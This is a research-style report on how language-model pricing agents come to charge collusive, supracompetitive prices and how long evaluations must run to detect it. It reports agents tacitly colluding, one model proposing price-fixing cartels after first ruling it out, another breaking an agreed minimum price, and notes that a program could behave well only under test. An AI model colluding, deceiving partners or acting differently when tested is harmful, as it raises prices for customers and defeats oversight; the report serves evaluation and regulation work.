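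A field study would need a finer timescale than the German one. At nine prices a day, the 300 periods in Fish and colleagues' experiments would take about 33 days. If prices rose that quickly at real firms, a study that grouped its results into half-years would show high margins from the first half-year onwards, with no visible delay.

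## How do prices move over time when language models set them?

Language-model agents have taken between about a dozen and several hundred periods to reach supracompetitive prices. Prices rose from cost in some experiments and fell from a very high opening price in others. Some agents settled on a narrow price range early and stayed there. Much of the variation comes from how researchers set up the market and defined the start of collusion.

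### What changes from one period to the next

A Q-learning agent learns by changing its table. A language model's weights, the numbers that its training produced, stay the same throughout a run. Only the text it receives changes. In the design of Fish and colleagues, one period works like this:

$$(p_t,\,N_t)\sim F(I,\,H_t,\,N_{t-1})$$

I stands for the instruction, which never changes, H for the market history, and N for the notes the model writes for itself. F is the fixed model, which produces a price p and new notes. The ~ sign means the output is partly random, so the same text can lead to different prices. Any lasting drift in prices therefore has to come through the history or the notes.

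The history grows for the first 100 periods. After that, each new period replaces the oldest, so in period 300 the history contains nothing from before period 200. The model also keeps one file of plans and one of insights, and it overwrites both every period. If a price does badly in period 20, that result is gone from the history in period 121, and the model still has the lesson only if it has kept copying it into its notes.

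This can keep prices from changing, because once both agents have charged about 1.80 for 100 periods, the history no longer includes profits earned at any other price.

Other researchers use the same basic loop with different histories and notes.

| | Han and colleagues | Fish and colleagues | *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | DeepSeek-R1, 32-billion-parameter version |
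| Recent history | 20 rounds | 100 periods | 100 periods |
| What the agent carries forward | Its pricing strategies, with 20-round averages going back 400 rounds | Plans and insights | Its latest pricing strategy |
| How often it revises this | Every 20 rounds | Every period | Every period |
| First price | Set by the researchers, usually at cost | Chosen by the agent | Chosen by the agent |

None of these agents knows the demand formula, so each has to learn how customers respond to prices. Fish and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 set prices for a firm without competitors. In all three runs it found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods, and from then on it earned 99 per cent of the maximum profit in 96 per cent of periods. Two competing agents may therefore spend much of their first 100 periods just learning about demand.

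### Climbing from cost

The clearest case of a gradual rise comes from Han and colleagues. Their two GPT-4 agents started at a price of 2, equal to their unit cost. In the prompt, the researchers encouraged the agents to explore prices actively and told them the goal was to maximise their own profit, not to beat the other firm.

The agents first explored prices around the Bertrand–Nash price of 6 and then moved up to the monopoly price of 8. Raising prices further didn't increase their profits, and after a few attempts to undercut each other, they settled at about 7. The main runs lasted 800 rounds and the stricter stopping rule required 400 steady rounds, so a run that met the rule must have settled by about round 400. This fits the paper's statement that stable collusion took more than 300 rounds to form.

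The demand formula may explain why the agents stopped halfway. Each firm sells 1,400 units, minus 200 times its own price, plus 100 times its rival's price.

| Both firms charge | Profit per firm | Extra profit from the best one-round undercut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 113 |
| 8 | 3,600 | 450 |

At a price of 7, the firms already have a profit gain of 0.75. Raising the price to 8 would earn each firm only another 100 per round but would make undercutting four times as tempting. Han and colleagues did not test whether this kept prices at 7.

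Another of their experiments shows how strongly the text affects the drift. They let two agents talk to each other before setting prices, saved the run at round 400, and continued it both with and without conversation, using the same model weights. Prices levelled off almost immediately when the agents could no longer talk, but kept rising slowly towards 8 when they could.

Prices do not always settle. In this study, price wars recurred when the prompt asked the agents to price aggressively, which made them react to even small undercuts. One such run lasted the maximum 2,000 rounds, so it apparently never met either stopping rule. Bichler and colleagues also found recurring patterns in some markets that mixed different kinds of language-model agents, where agents set a high price and then regularly undercut it to win customers.

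### Coming down from a high opening price

When agents choose their own first price, the prompt gives them little to base it on besides the unit cost and the price ceiling. In the experiments of Fish and colleagues, the unit cost is 1 and the ceiling is 4.51, more than twice the monopoly price. In one example from their appendix, an agent opened at 1.50 to attract customers with a price slightly above cost. Its rival opened at 2.76, which happens to be the midpoint between cost and the ceiling.

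Another example in the appendix lists the first nine periods of a run whose prompt differed slightly from those in the main experiment. The profit gains in the table come from the standard demand formula.

| Period | First agent | Second agent | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 0.55 |
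| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

The average price in period 1 was 2.63, far above the competitive level. This high price can't have been collusive, because neither agent had seen the other's prices yet. It wasn't profitable either, since the second agent sold almost nothing.

By period 9 both agents were charging 1.80 and earning close to monopoly profits, but each had just cut its price by 0.05. If they had continued at that rate, they would have reached the Bertrand–Nash price of 1.47 about seven periods later. The first agent's notes recommended pricing 0.25 to 0.50 below the competitor, though it wasn't doing so at that point. The run shows that these agents could reach high prices, but nine periods are too few to tell whether they would have kept them.

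Prices came down more slowly in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where both agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95. In a run the paper describes as representative, one agent opened at 5.00 and then moved between 2.00 and 2.50, while the other stayed between 1.80 and 2.00. Their prices converged after about 75 periods of exploration and settled at 1.79 and 1.80. In period 16, while prices were still moving, one agent was already giving avoiding a price war as a reason for its price.

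Over ten runs, such patient pairs charged 1.80 on average. Their runs lasted 195 periods on average, but the stopping rule requires 100 stable periods, so prices settled after about 95. Pairs that cared only about immediate profit, and so had no reason to collude, still took about 59 periods to settle.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports a small pilot with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. Five pairs of agents set prices for 30 periods in the standard market, using the prompt from Fish and colleagues that stresses profit. Cahyono counted collusion as formed in the second period in which both prices were between 1.70, halfway between the Bertrand–Nash and monopoly prices, and 2.32, 20 per cent above the monopoly price. Collusion formed in three markets, in periods 13, 21 and 23. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price.

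Agents with no history opened near the price ceiling, so the three dates seem to mark when prices had fallen far enough to enter the range. A pair on its way to competitive prices would also pass through that range, and would meet the definition if it stayed there for two periods. But when Cahyono continued the three markets for another ten periods each, both prices stayed within the range throughout.

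The pilot also provides direct evidence that the history and notes keep the price stable. Cahyono restarted the same three markets with one or both agents replaced by fresh copies of the same model, which had none of the old agents' history. Both prices were within the range in only 9 of 30 periods when one agent was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were. The new agents raised prices back towards the ceiling.

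The pilot covered only five markets, too few to show how often GPT-6-Luna colludes or how long it usually takes. It does show that prices can still be above the monopoly level when a 30-period run ends.

### Locking in early

An agent can also stop exploring before it has found a good price. Fish and colleagues list sentences from their agents' plans, with the period in which the agent wrote each one. Many of these sentences name a price range. The table converts some of the ranges to the standard market, where a unit costs 1, by dividing out the currency scale.

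| Prompt | Period | Price range in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing profit | 11 | 2.40–2.45 |
| Stressing profit | 23 | 2.10–2.20 |
| Stressing profit | 42 | 2.27–2.29 |
| Stressing profit | 56 | 2.25–2.26 |
| Stressing profit | 142 | 1.72–1.79 |
| Stressing profit | 242 | 2.11–2.17 |
| Mentioning undercutting | 17 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Mentioning undercutting | 37 | 1.68–1.95 |
| Mentioning undercutting | 191 | 1.60–1.65 |
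| Mentioning undercutting | 271 | 1.52–1.55 |
| Mentioning undercutting | 271 | 1.42–1.49 |

Within the first 60 periods, some agents committed to a price range only a few cents wide. An agent that plans to stay between 2.25 and 2.26 will learn almost nothing about other prices. It may also give up a lot of profit. If both firms charge 2.25, their profit gain is only 0.37, about the same as if both charged 1.58. Both would earn more if they lowered their prices to the monopoly level.

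Prices stuck at that level therefore look more like the result of poor exploration than of successful collusion. They still harm customers and count as collusion in the broad sense.

With the prompt that mentions undercutting, the planned price ranges in the table are lower in later periods. Planned prices may have declined slowly, but the sentences come from a collection that covers many runs, so the runs themselves could also differ. One of the ranges from period 271 includes the Bertrand–Nash price, so at least one agent was planning to charge roughly competitive prices near the end of its run.

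Agents can get stuck at low prices too. When Han and colleagues removed the encouragement to explore from the prompt, agents that had started at cost rarely tried other prices, and over 400 rounds they barely moved towards a settled price. The same model reached prices of about 7 when the prompt encouraged it to explore, but an observer who saw only the agents without that encouragement might conclude that they don't collude.

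### Where prices stood after 300 periods

Fish and colleagues carried out their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, with 21 runs for each of their two prompts. In the prompt that stressed profit, they also warned against actions that undermine profitability, and in the one that mentioned undercutting, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options.

Prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69 with the prompt that mentions undercutting, almost halfway from the Bertrand–Nash to the monopoly price, and the profit gain was 0.55. Prices were higher with the other prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level.

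Small random changes in demand made little difference to these results. Prices also stayed above the competitive level when one firm had a better product. In 12 more runs, Fish and colleagues changed the undercutting prompt to state that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. In theory this should weaken collusion, but the average price was again 1.69. The instruction may have been too vague to matter, because it did not specify how much less to value later profit.

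In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stresses profit. The average price over the last 50 periods of 21 runs was 1.79, and the median was 1.72. The average price was about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and average profit was 43 per cent of the way, though Fish and colleagues describe both as about halfway.

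If both firms had charged the average price of 1.79 throughout, their profit gain would have been 0.89, twice what they achieved. So in many runs the two firms must have charged different prices, kept changing them, or priced well above the monopoly level.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found even higher prices with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from 2025. In five runs, pairs of patient agents settled at an average price of 2.31 after 228 periods, or about 128 excluding the 100 stable periods. That price is 57 per cent above the competitive price, but the profit gain is only 0.14. An agent could more than double its profit for one period by cutting its price to about 1.76, and both would earn more if they lowered their prices together. Judged by price alone, these agents would seem far more collusive than the DeepSeek pairs, which priced at 1.80 but had a profit gain of about 0.90.

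Prices also depend on what a model has learned before the run. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had GPT-4o agents compete in a repeated pricing game. Prices approached the monopoly level when the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, and were still slightly above the competitive level when it emphasised competition.

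Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of the model on a small set of examples from simple economic games, such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Both charged less than the original model with either prompt. With the competitive prompt, the self-interested version charged the Bertrand–Nash price and the other charged well below it. The examples were not about pricing, so a model's general behaviour in strategic situations seems to affect the prices it sets.

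### Why studies report both quick and gradual collusion

Fish and colleagues write that their agents reach supracompetitive prices quickly, while Han and colleagues describe agents that gradually develop a tacit understanding. Both studies used GPT-4, and both descriptions are reasonable.

Fish and colleagues compare language models with Q-learning. Their runs last 300 periods, while Q-learning agents needed 850,000 on average at the midpoint settings of Calvano and colleagues, about 2,800 times as many. By that standard, the 300 or more rounds in Han and colleagues' experiment are also quick.

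Han and colleagues' agents also started at cost, so their prices had to rise before they could exceed the competitive level, whereas an agent that opens near a high ceiling exceeds it from the first period. They reviewed their strategy only every 20 rounds, which gave them just 15 reviews in 300 rounds.

The definition of collusion can change the reported time even more. In the nine-period example above, both prices were between 1.70 and 2.32 in periods 2 and 6, so Cahyono would date collusion to period 6. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* requires 100 periods of similar prices. Those could have begun in period 7, so the same run would have met that rule in period 106 at the earliest.

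How quickly agents reach collusion can depend on the measure, even within one run. When Han and colleagues let their agents talk, stable collusion formed within 50 rounds by their definition, but prices took about 1,000 rounds to get close to the monopoly level. The definition requires 100 steady rounds, so it must date collusion from the start of that stretch.

The published averages from Fish and colleagues' main experiment do not show when prices became supracompetitive. The average of 1.69 could come from prices that had been steady since period 50 or from prices still falling from a high opening level. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one fixed time horizon and leave other horizons to future research.

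## What makes language-model agents quicker or slower to reach high prices?

Most of the experiments in the last section paired an agent with a copy of itself. Real firms may use different models, give them different data and face several rivals. These differences affect both the level of prices and how long they take to settle. Some changes that lower prices also make them settle sooner.

### Rivals that differ

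*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* started with the pair of patient agents that settled at 1.80 and changed one feature at a time, running each version ten times for up to 1,000 periods. The times below exclude the 100 periods of similar prices that the stopping rule requires.

| Market | Average price | Above competitive price | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 95 |
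| One patient agent, one that wants immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% | 41 |
| One agent cannot see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 51 |
| Larger model and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 358 |
| Language model and trained Q-learning agent, frozen | 1.51 | 2% | Not within 1,000 |
| Language model and trained Q-learning agent, still learning | 1.58 | 8% | Not within 1,000 |

When the agents differed in patience, one of them gave up much more profit than the other to keep prices high. In one run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The demand formula implies that the patient agent gave up about 5 per cent of the profit it could have earned in each period, and the impatient agent less than 1 per cent.

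Hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowered prices further. The paper's theory is that a firm has less to fear from undercutting a rival that may not notice. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ and then returns to the competitive price for ever, high prices are stable when

$$\delta\;\geq\;\frac{g}{g+\rho\,l}$$

Here g is the one-period gain from undercutting and l is the loss in each later period. At the monopoly price in the standard market, g is 0.074 and l is 0.115. The threshold is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten.

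The agents' discount factor was 0.95, so in theory they could have colluded even if the uninformed agent noticed only one price cut in 25. It almost certainly noticed at least that many, because its rival's most tempting cut would have lowered its profit by about 40 per cent. The uninformed agent's behaviour is a likelier explanation than missed cuts. In one run it settled on 1.60 early and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices, and the rival eventually undercut it at 1.55.

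The pair with a larger and a smaller model took almost four times as long to settle as two larger models, but its prices were high well before that. In one run, over the first 344 periods, the larger model charged 1.82 on average and the smaller one 1.89, both above the level at which they later settled. The smaller model kept experimenting, changing its price 83 times while the larger one changed its price 48 times. Dating collusion by the price level would therefore have placed it much earlier than waiting for the two prices to agree.

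The result with Q-learning rivals is harder to interpret. The paper concludes that the two kinds of agent cannot interpret each other's signals. But trained Q-learning agents also collude poorly with unfamiliar Q-learning rivals until they have had tens of thousands of periods to adapt, so a limit of 1,000 periods would have been too short even for a pair that could eventually collude.

The Q-learning agents may also have been poorly trained. The paper gives β as 0.004, a thousand times the value Calvano and colleagues used in their main experiment. If that figure is right, each agent made only about 250 random choices in training, instead of 250,000.

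The paper also reports some of these comparisons for GPT-5-mini, which had priced far above the monopoly level when both agents were patient. The average price fell from 2.31 to 2.00 when the agents differed in patience, and to 2.09 when they differed in data. The paper describes this as weaker collusion, but the lower prices brought the sellers much closer to monopoly profit. Two firms that both charge 2.00 have a profit gain of 0.96, compared with 0.14 at 2.31. Settling times varied too much across the five runs of each version to show which version settled faster.

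### More sellers

The paper reports prices 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. All three figures use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, although the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The table recalculates the figures from the demand formula. The profit gain assumes that all sellers charge the price shown.

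| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Above competitive price | Profit gain | Periods until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.9 | 95 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.0 | 108 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.6 | 442 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.4 | Not within 1,000 |

Three sellers settled about as quickly as two, almost exactly at the monopoly price. Four sellers took much longer and charged lower prices, though still well above their own competitive price.

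The correction matters most for five sellers. Their prices were 15 per cent above the correct competitive benchmark, so the 3 per cent given earlier makes them look far more competitive than they were. Even 15 per cent may be too low, because for runs that never settled the paper reports the lowest seller's price in period 1,000. The sellers did not settle on a common price within 1,000 periods, but their prices were above the competitive level throughout. It is unclear whether prices would have risen or fallen in a longer run.

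### Which model sets the price

Four sellers can also settle on prices within a few periods if they use a different model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran the standard test market with four firms for 200 periods. The firms used the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The table shows the markets in which all four firms used the same model.

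| Model | Average opening price | Average profit gain | Runs that settled | Course of prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.50 | 0.79 | 19 | Fixed within 10 to 15 periods, between 1.75 and 2.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.00 | 0.72 | 19 | Fixed early, but at 3.00 in four runs |
| DeepSeek Flash | 2.74 | 0.24 | 14 | Half the runs near the competitive price, half between 1.6 and 2.2 |
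| GPT-5 nano | 1.87 | −0.15 | 0 | Mostly drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2 |

Every Claude agent opened at exactly 2.50 and every Gemini agent at exactly 3.00. They may have settled so quickly because identical agents that start from the same price have little difference in price to resolve.

Agents that settled quickly didn't always earn high profits. In the four Gemini runs that stayed at 3.00, each firm earned about 0.03 per period. If one firm alone had cut its price to 2.00, it would have earned 0.49, but the agents described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT agents, by contrast, kept moving towards their rivals' prices without settling, even when Lee extended the runs to 300 periods in a pilot.

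Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents had the highest profit gain, 0.92, and all 20 runs settled. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the gain was 0.73, three times that of DeepSeek alone. But with one agent of each model, it was 0.02. Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts with a high price and stops cutting it while it is still high, so rivals that also stop adjusting settle at high prices too. The pattern is plausible, but none of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets remained significant on the main test after correction for multiple comparisons.

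Only 6 of the 60 runs that paired two GPT agents with two agents of another model settled, compared with 50 of 60 among the other pairings. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which studied 30-round markets where buyers and sellers both made offers, also found that groups of different models are not always less prone to collusion. Sellers in those markets colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other.

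Threats of retaliation probably did not keep prices high in Lee's markets. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only about one time in five. DeepSeek agents benefited from this in markets shared with Gemini, where they charged 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85 and earned more. The high prices therefore look more like spurious than genuine collusion. However, Lee counted rivals' price cuts of as little as a cent, and the agents might have reacted differently to a deep cut.

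Lee also considered ending runs early once prices seemed stable, but the pilot showed that this would have cut off late price changes and affected some models more than others. How well a short run predicts later results also depends on the market. In Claude markets, ranking the runs by profit gain in periods 51 to 100 gave almost the same order as in periods 151 to 200, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In markets that combined Gemini and GPT, the correlation was 0.54.

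### What the agent sees

The same model can reach high or competitive prices, depending on the information it receives. Bichler and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3 Flash in their market for identical products, where prices range from a cost of 0.10 to a ceiling of 0.36. They compared two agent designs, pairing each with a copy of itself.

| | Single-price agent | Distribution agent |
|---|---|---|
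| Output | One price every period | Probabilities for 21 prices, every 25 periods |
| History | Each of the last 100 periods, with the rival's prices | A summary of its own results at each price over 75 periods |
| Instruction | Adapted from Fish and colleagues' profit-stressing prompt | Neutral |
| Run length | 300 periods | 2,000 periods |
| Customers' share of the total gain from trade | 15% | 95% |

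The single-price agents kept prices high, even though standard learning programs usually compete in this market. The distribution agents also started with high prices, but these fell quickly and stayed near the lowest on the grid.

To find the cause, Bichler and colleagues changed the single-price design step by step in the standard test market. On a scale where 0 is the Bertrand–Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original agents scored close to 1. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Making both changes lowered it further.

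When all the changes were combined and the agents made a decision only every 50 periods, the score was 0.13. Over 15,000 periods, each agent made 300 decisions, as many as the single-price agents made, so fewer chances to learn can't explain the low prices.

Bichler and colleagues propose that the information changes what the agent reasons about. An agent that sees its rival's prices can consider how the rival would respond to a price cut. In the market for identical products, the single-price agents mentioned the rival's reactions, price wars or related ideas in their notes 94 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the distribution agents. The distribution agents wrote mostly about which of their own prices had sold.

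To describe how the distribution agents search, Bichler and colleagues fitted a simple rule. It numbers the 21 prices from 0 to 20 and gives price k the score

$$S_k=v_k-0.018\,f_k-0.096\,(k-m)_+$$

Here v is the recent profit at that price as a share of the highest possible profit, f measures recent failures to sell, and m is the price the agent has lately used most. The last term penalises each step above m. If an agent wins the whole market at two neighbouring prices, v is 0.05 higher at the higher price, because there are 20 price steps between cost and the ceiling. The penalty for that step is 0.096, so the higher price scores worse even though it earns more.

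The full rule also keeps much of the previous distribution and occasionally tries slightly higher prices. In runs not used to fit the rule, replacing the language model with it gave final prices that differed from the model's by 0.02 on average. The rule explains why two such agents drift down together, but it doesn't describe the single-price agents.

The rival's behaviour affected how quickly the single-price agents reached high prices, and whether they stayed there. These results come from single runs:

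- Against a fixed rule that raised its price one step after each sale and lowered it after a period without one, both prices reached the ceiling by period 21.
- Four single-price agents failed in their first attempts to raise prices, but all held the ceiling from period 74. With three, prices kept falling and jumping back up.
- Against a full-information learner called coin betting, the agent kept its price high for about 200 periods while the learner undercut it. It then gave up, and both prices fell to about 0.19. Joint profit dropped from 68 per cent of the monopoly level in periods 51 to 100 to 30 per cent in the last 50 periods.

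A test of the last pair that ended at period 200 would have missed the fall.

Hiding prices does not always restore competition either. In another single run, Bichler and colleagues paired a single-price agent with an agent that set probabilities every period. When each could see the other's prices, they settled near the ceiling after about 45 periods. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, it learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, and its prices followed its rival's up and down. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 periods, lower than when both agents could see prices but still far above cost.

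### Instructions, penalties and training

A direct instruction can greatly affect prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that telling patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered their average price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. At that price each firm earns about a tenth of the Bertrand–Nash profit, so a firm would have little reason to keep the instruction in its prompt.

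Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the main experiment of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the prompt that stresses profit, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Bertrand–Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the prompt that mentions undercutting, the average price was below the Bertrand–Nash price, whereas GPT-4 had averaged 1.69 with the same prompt.

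Garra then tried three ways of lowering prices. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but didn't remove the markup. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices under the profit-stressing prompt close to the Bertrand–Nash level. This penalty follows a model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower a cartel's long-run price but a fixed fine does not. Adding a seller that entered at random lowered prices the most, to below the competitive benchmark for that market.

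In the repetition of the main experiment, Garra summarised each 300-period run by its average over the last 50 periods. That average doesn't show whether an intervention prevents high prices or only delays them. The difference matters most for the warning, which leaves the reward for high prices unchanged, because an agent that keeps earning more at higher prices may gradually record this in its notes. Expected damages remove the reward, so their effect would probably last longer.

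Training can make an agent less sensitive to its instructions. Lu and colleagues found that the gap between prices under the collusive and competitive prompts was largest for the original GPT-4o, smaller for the self-interested fine-tuned version, and smallest for the version trained on moral preferences. With the collusive prompt, all three still charged more than the Bertrand–Nash price.

This training changes the model's weights before the first period, so the change remains when old prices drop out of the agent's history. But the agent also learns from the market, and the training's effect may weaken as profitable high prices accumulate in that history. The agent's price level under each prompt doesn't show whether this happens. Testing it would require following trained and untrained agents through the same long runs.

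### Retraining between runs

In all these experiments, the language model's weights stay fixed during a run, but a provider may later retrain it on data from the markets where it sets prices. Cao and Hu (2026) model sellers that share one language model, which is retrained on market outcomes, and find that collusion can build up from one round of retraining to the next.

A calculation with the standard test market shows how this could begin. Suppose a shared model recommends 1.92 half the time and 1.47 the other half, and retraining makes it recommend whichever price earned more more often. If the two sellers' recommendations are independent, 1.92 earns 0.23 on average and 1.47 earns 0.29, so retraining favours the lower price. If the sellers receive the same recommendation 90 per cent of the time, 1.92 earns 0.32 and 1.47 earns 0.24, so retraining favours the higher price. The higher price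 earns more once the recommendations match more than about two-thirds of the time.

Neither seller needs to punish the other for this to happen. The higher price looks better in the data because a seller that charges it usually faces a rival charging it too. A seller could still earn more by ignoring the recommendation and undercutting, but the training data would contain few examples of that.

Here, time should be measured in retraining rounds. A run with fixed weights, whether it lasts 300 periods or 300,000, would show only how one version of the model sets prices. To detect a gradual rise in prices, a tester would have to repeat the same test on each new version and compare the results.

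## Do short evaluations miss collusion, and how long should one run?

Short evaluations miss some collusion because agents can start colluding after the test ends. If two agents compete for all 50 periods of a test, they might begin colluding in period 51 or period 5,000, or never. How much collusion a short test misses depends on the distribution of onset times (the periods in which collusion begins), but most studies report only an average onset time or none at all.

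### What a run without collusion shows

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every pair of agents eventually colludes and that onset times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 195 periods. That is the average time patient pairs took to meet the stopping rule in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. In an exponential distribution, the chance that collusion starts in the next period is always the same, here about 1 in 195, however long the agents have already competed. The share of pairs that have started to collude by period t is then

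$$1-e^{-t/195}$$

A 50-period test would catch 23 per cent of these pairs and a 300-period test 79 per cent. Without the 100 stable periods that the rule requires, the mean is 95 periods, and the tests would catch 41 and 96 per cent respectively.

The number of runs matters too. If a share r of all runs shows collusion within the tested length, the chance that ten runs show none is (1 − r)¹⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when r is 0.26, so ten runs without collusion are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26 per cent. With 21 runs the limit is 13 per cent, and with four it is 53 per cent. These limits cover only collusion that starts within the run, so adding more 50-period runs gives no direct information about what happens after period 50.

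### When onset is delayed or never comes

Real agents are unlikely to start colluding at a constant rate. Language models often spend their first periods learning about demand, and Q-learning agents choose prices almost entirely at random for far longer. Some pairs may settle at competitive prices and never collude. The table compares the constant rate with two made-up alternatives.

| Assumed onset times | Caught by period 50 | By period 300 | By period 1,000 |
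|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 195 | 23% | 79% | 99% |
| None in the first 100 periods, then exponential, mean still 195 | 0% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| 60% of pairs as in the first row, the rest never | 14% | 47% | 60% |

In the last case, a researcher who saw collusion in 47 per cent of runs by period 300 and assumed a constant rate for all pairs would predict 88 per cent by period 1,000, but the true figure would be 60 per cent. The exponential assumption can therefore overstate later collusion as well as early collusion.

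It also affects how best to use a limited number of periods. Suppose researchers can run 3,000 periods in total and only one pair of agents in ten would ever collude. The next table gives the chance of seeing at least one case of collusion.

| How they divide the periods | Constant rate from the start | No onset in the first 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 60 runs of 50 | 75% | 0% |
| 10 runs of 300 | 56% | 60% |
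| 3 runs of 1,000 | 27% | 27% |

Many short runs work best if collusion can start at once, but they are useless if it can't. Runs of 300 periods do reasonably well in both cases.

### How long actual evaluations run

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making by language models, includes a test for collusion in the standard market. Two copies of a model set prices for 300 periods. The score is the average price over the last 50 periods, on a scale where 0 is the Bertrand–Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price. The researchers ran the test 21 times for each model except GPT-4.1, which they tested 12 times. They kept the test small because long runs with several agents are expensive.

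They also had each model set prices without a competitor in three 300-period runs. A model that cannot find the best price on its own may set odd prices against a competitor for reasons unrelated to collusion.

| Model | Collusion score | Solo runs that found the best price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |
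| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 |

GPT-5 looks competitive, and its scores varied little between runs. But in the experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, which used the same market and run length, GPT-5.2 charged prices about 70 per cent of the way to the monopoly level. Their agents had a different design and a higher reasoning setting. Run length can't explain the gap, so testing a second agent design may reveal more than testing the first one for longer.

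The score is also 1 for any average price above the monopoly level, so two agents stuck at an unprofitable 2.31 would score the same as perfect colluders.

Much longer tests exist, but they don't measure collusion. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. A competitive version, Arena, puts several agents at the same location. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026), lists 2,000 turns for both tests and 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown.

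Agents in Arena can email each other, so when they agree on prices, the collusion is explicit rather than tacit. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

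In one of these runs, Fable 5 first ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, but later considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization". An evaluator who stopped the run after the refusal would have recorded that the model doesn't collude.

A short test could also have overstated collusion in a later Arena game. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The proposal would have looked like the start of a cartel if the test had ended there.

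Long runs are expensive, so there are usually few of them. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) concludes that these three models do not collude. Each model ran six times alone, with no competitor to collude with, and four times in Arena. By the calculation above, four games without collusion are compatible with a collusion rate of up to 53 per cent. Year-long runs make late collusion easier to see, but four are too few to show that it is rare.

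A test may not need to be long when agents can talk to each other. In the auctions described in a forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, every model tested used a messaging channel to form cartels within eight rounds. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a second language model rated how much the sellers' written reasoning showed an intention to cooperate, separately from the prices they charged. Such ratings could reveal an attempt to coordinate before prices rise. But agents may write about cooperation without acting on it, or charge high prices without mentioning any plan to cooperate.

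### Auditing prices in the real market

A regulator could examine the prices an agent charges after deployment instead of guessing how long a simulation should last. Hartline, Long and Zhang propose this in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), partly because a simulation can cover only a tiny share of the situations a pricing program will meet. A program could also behave well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

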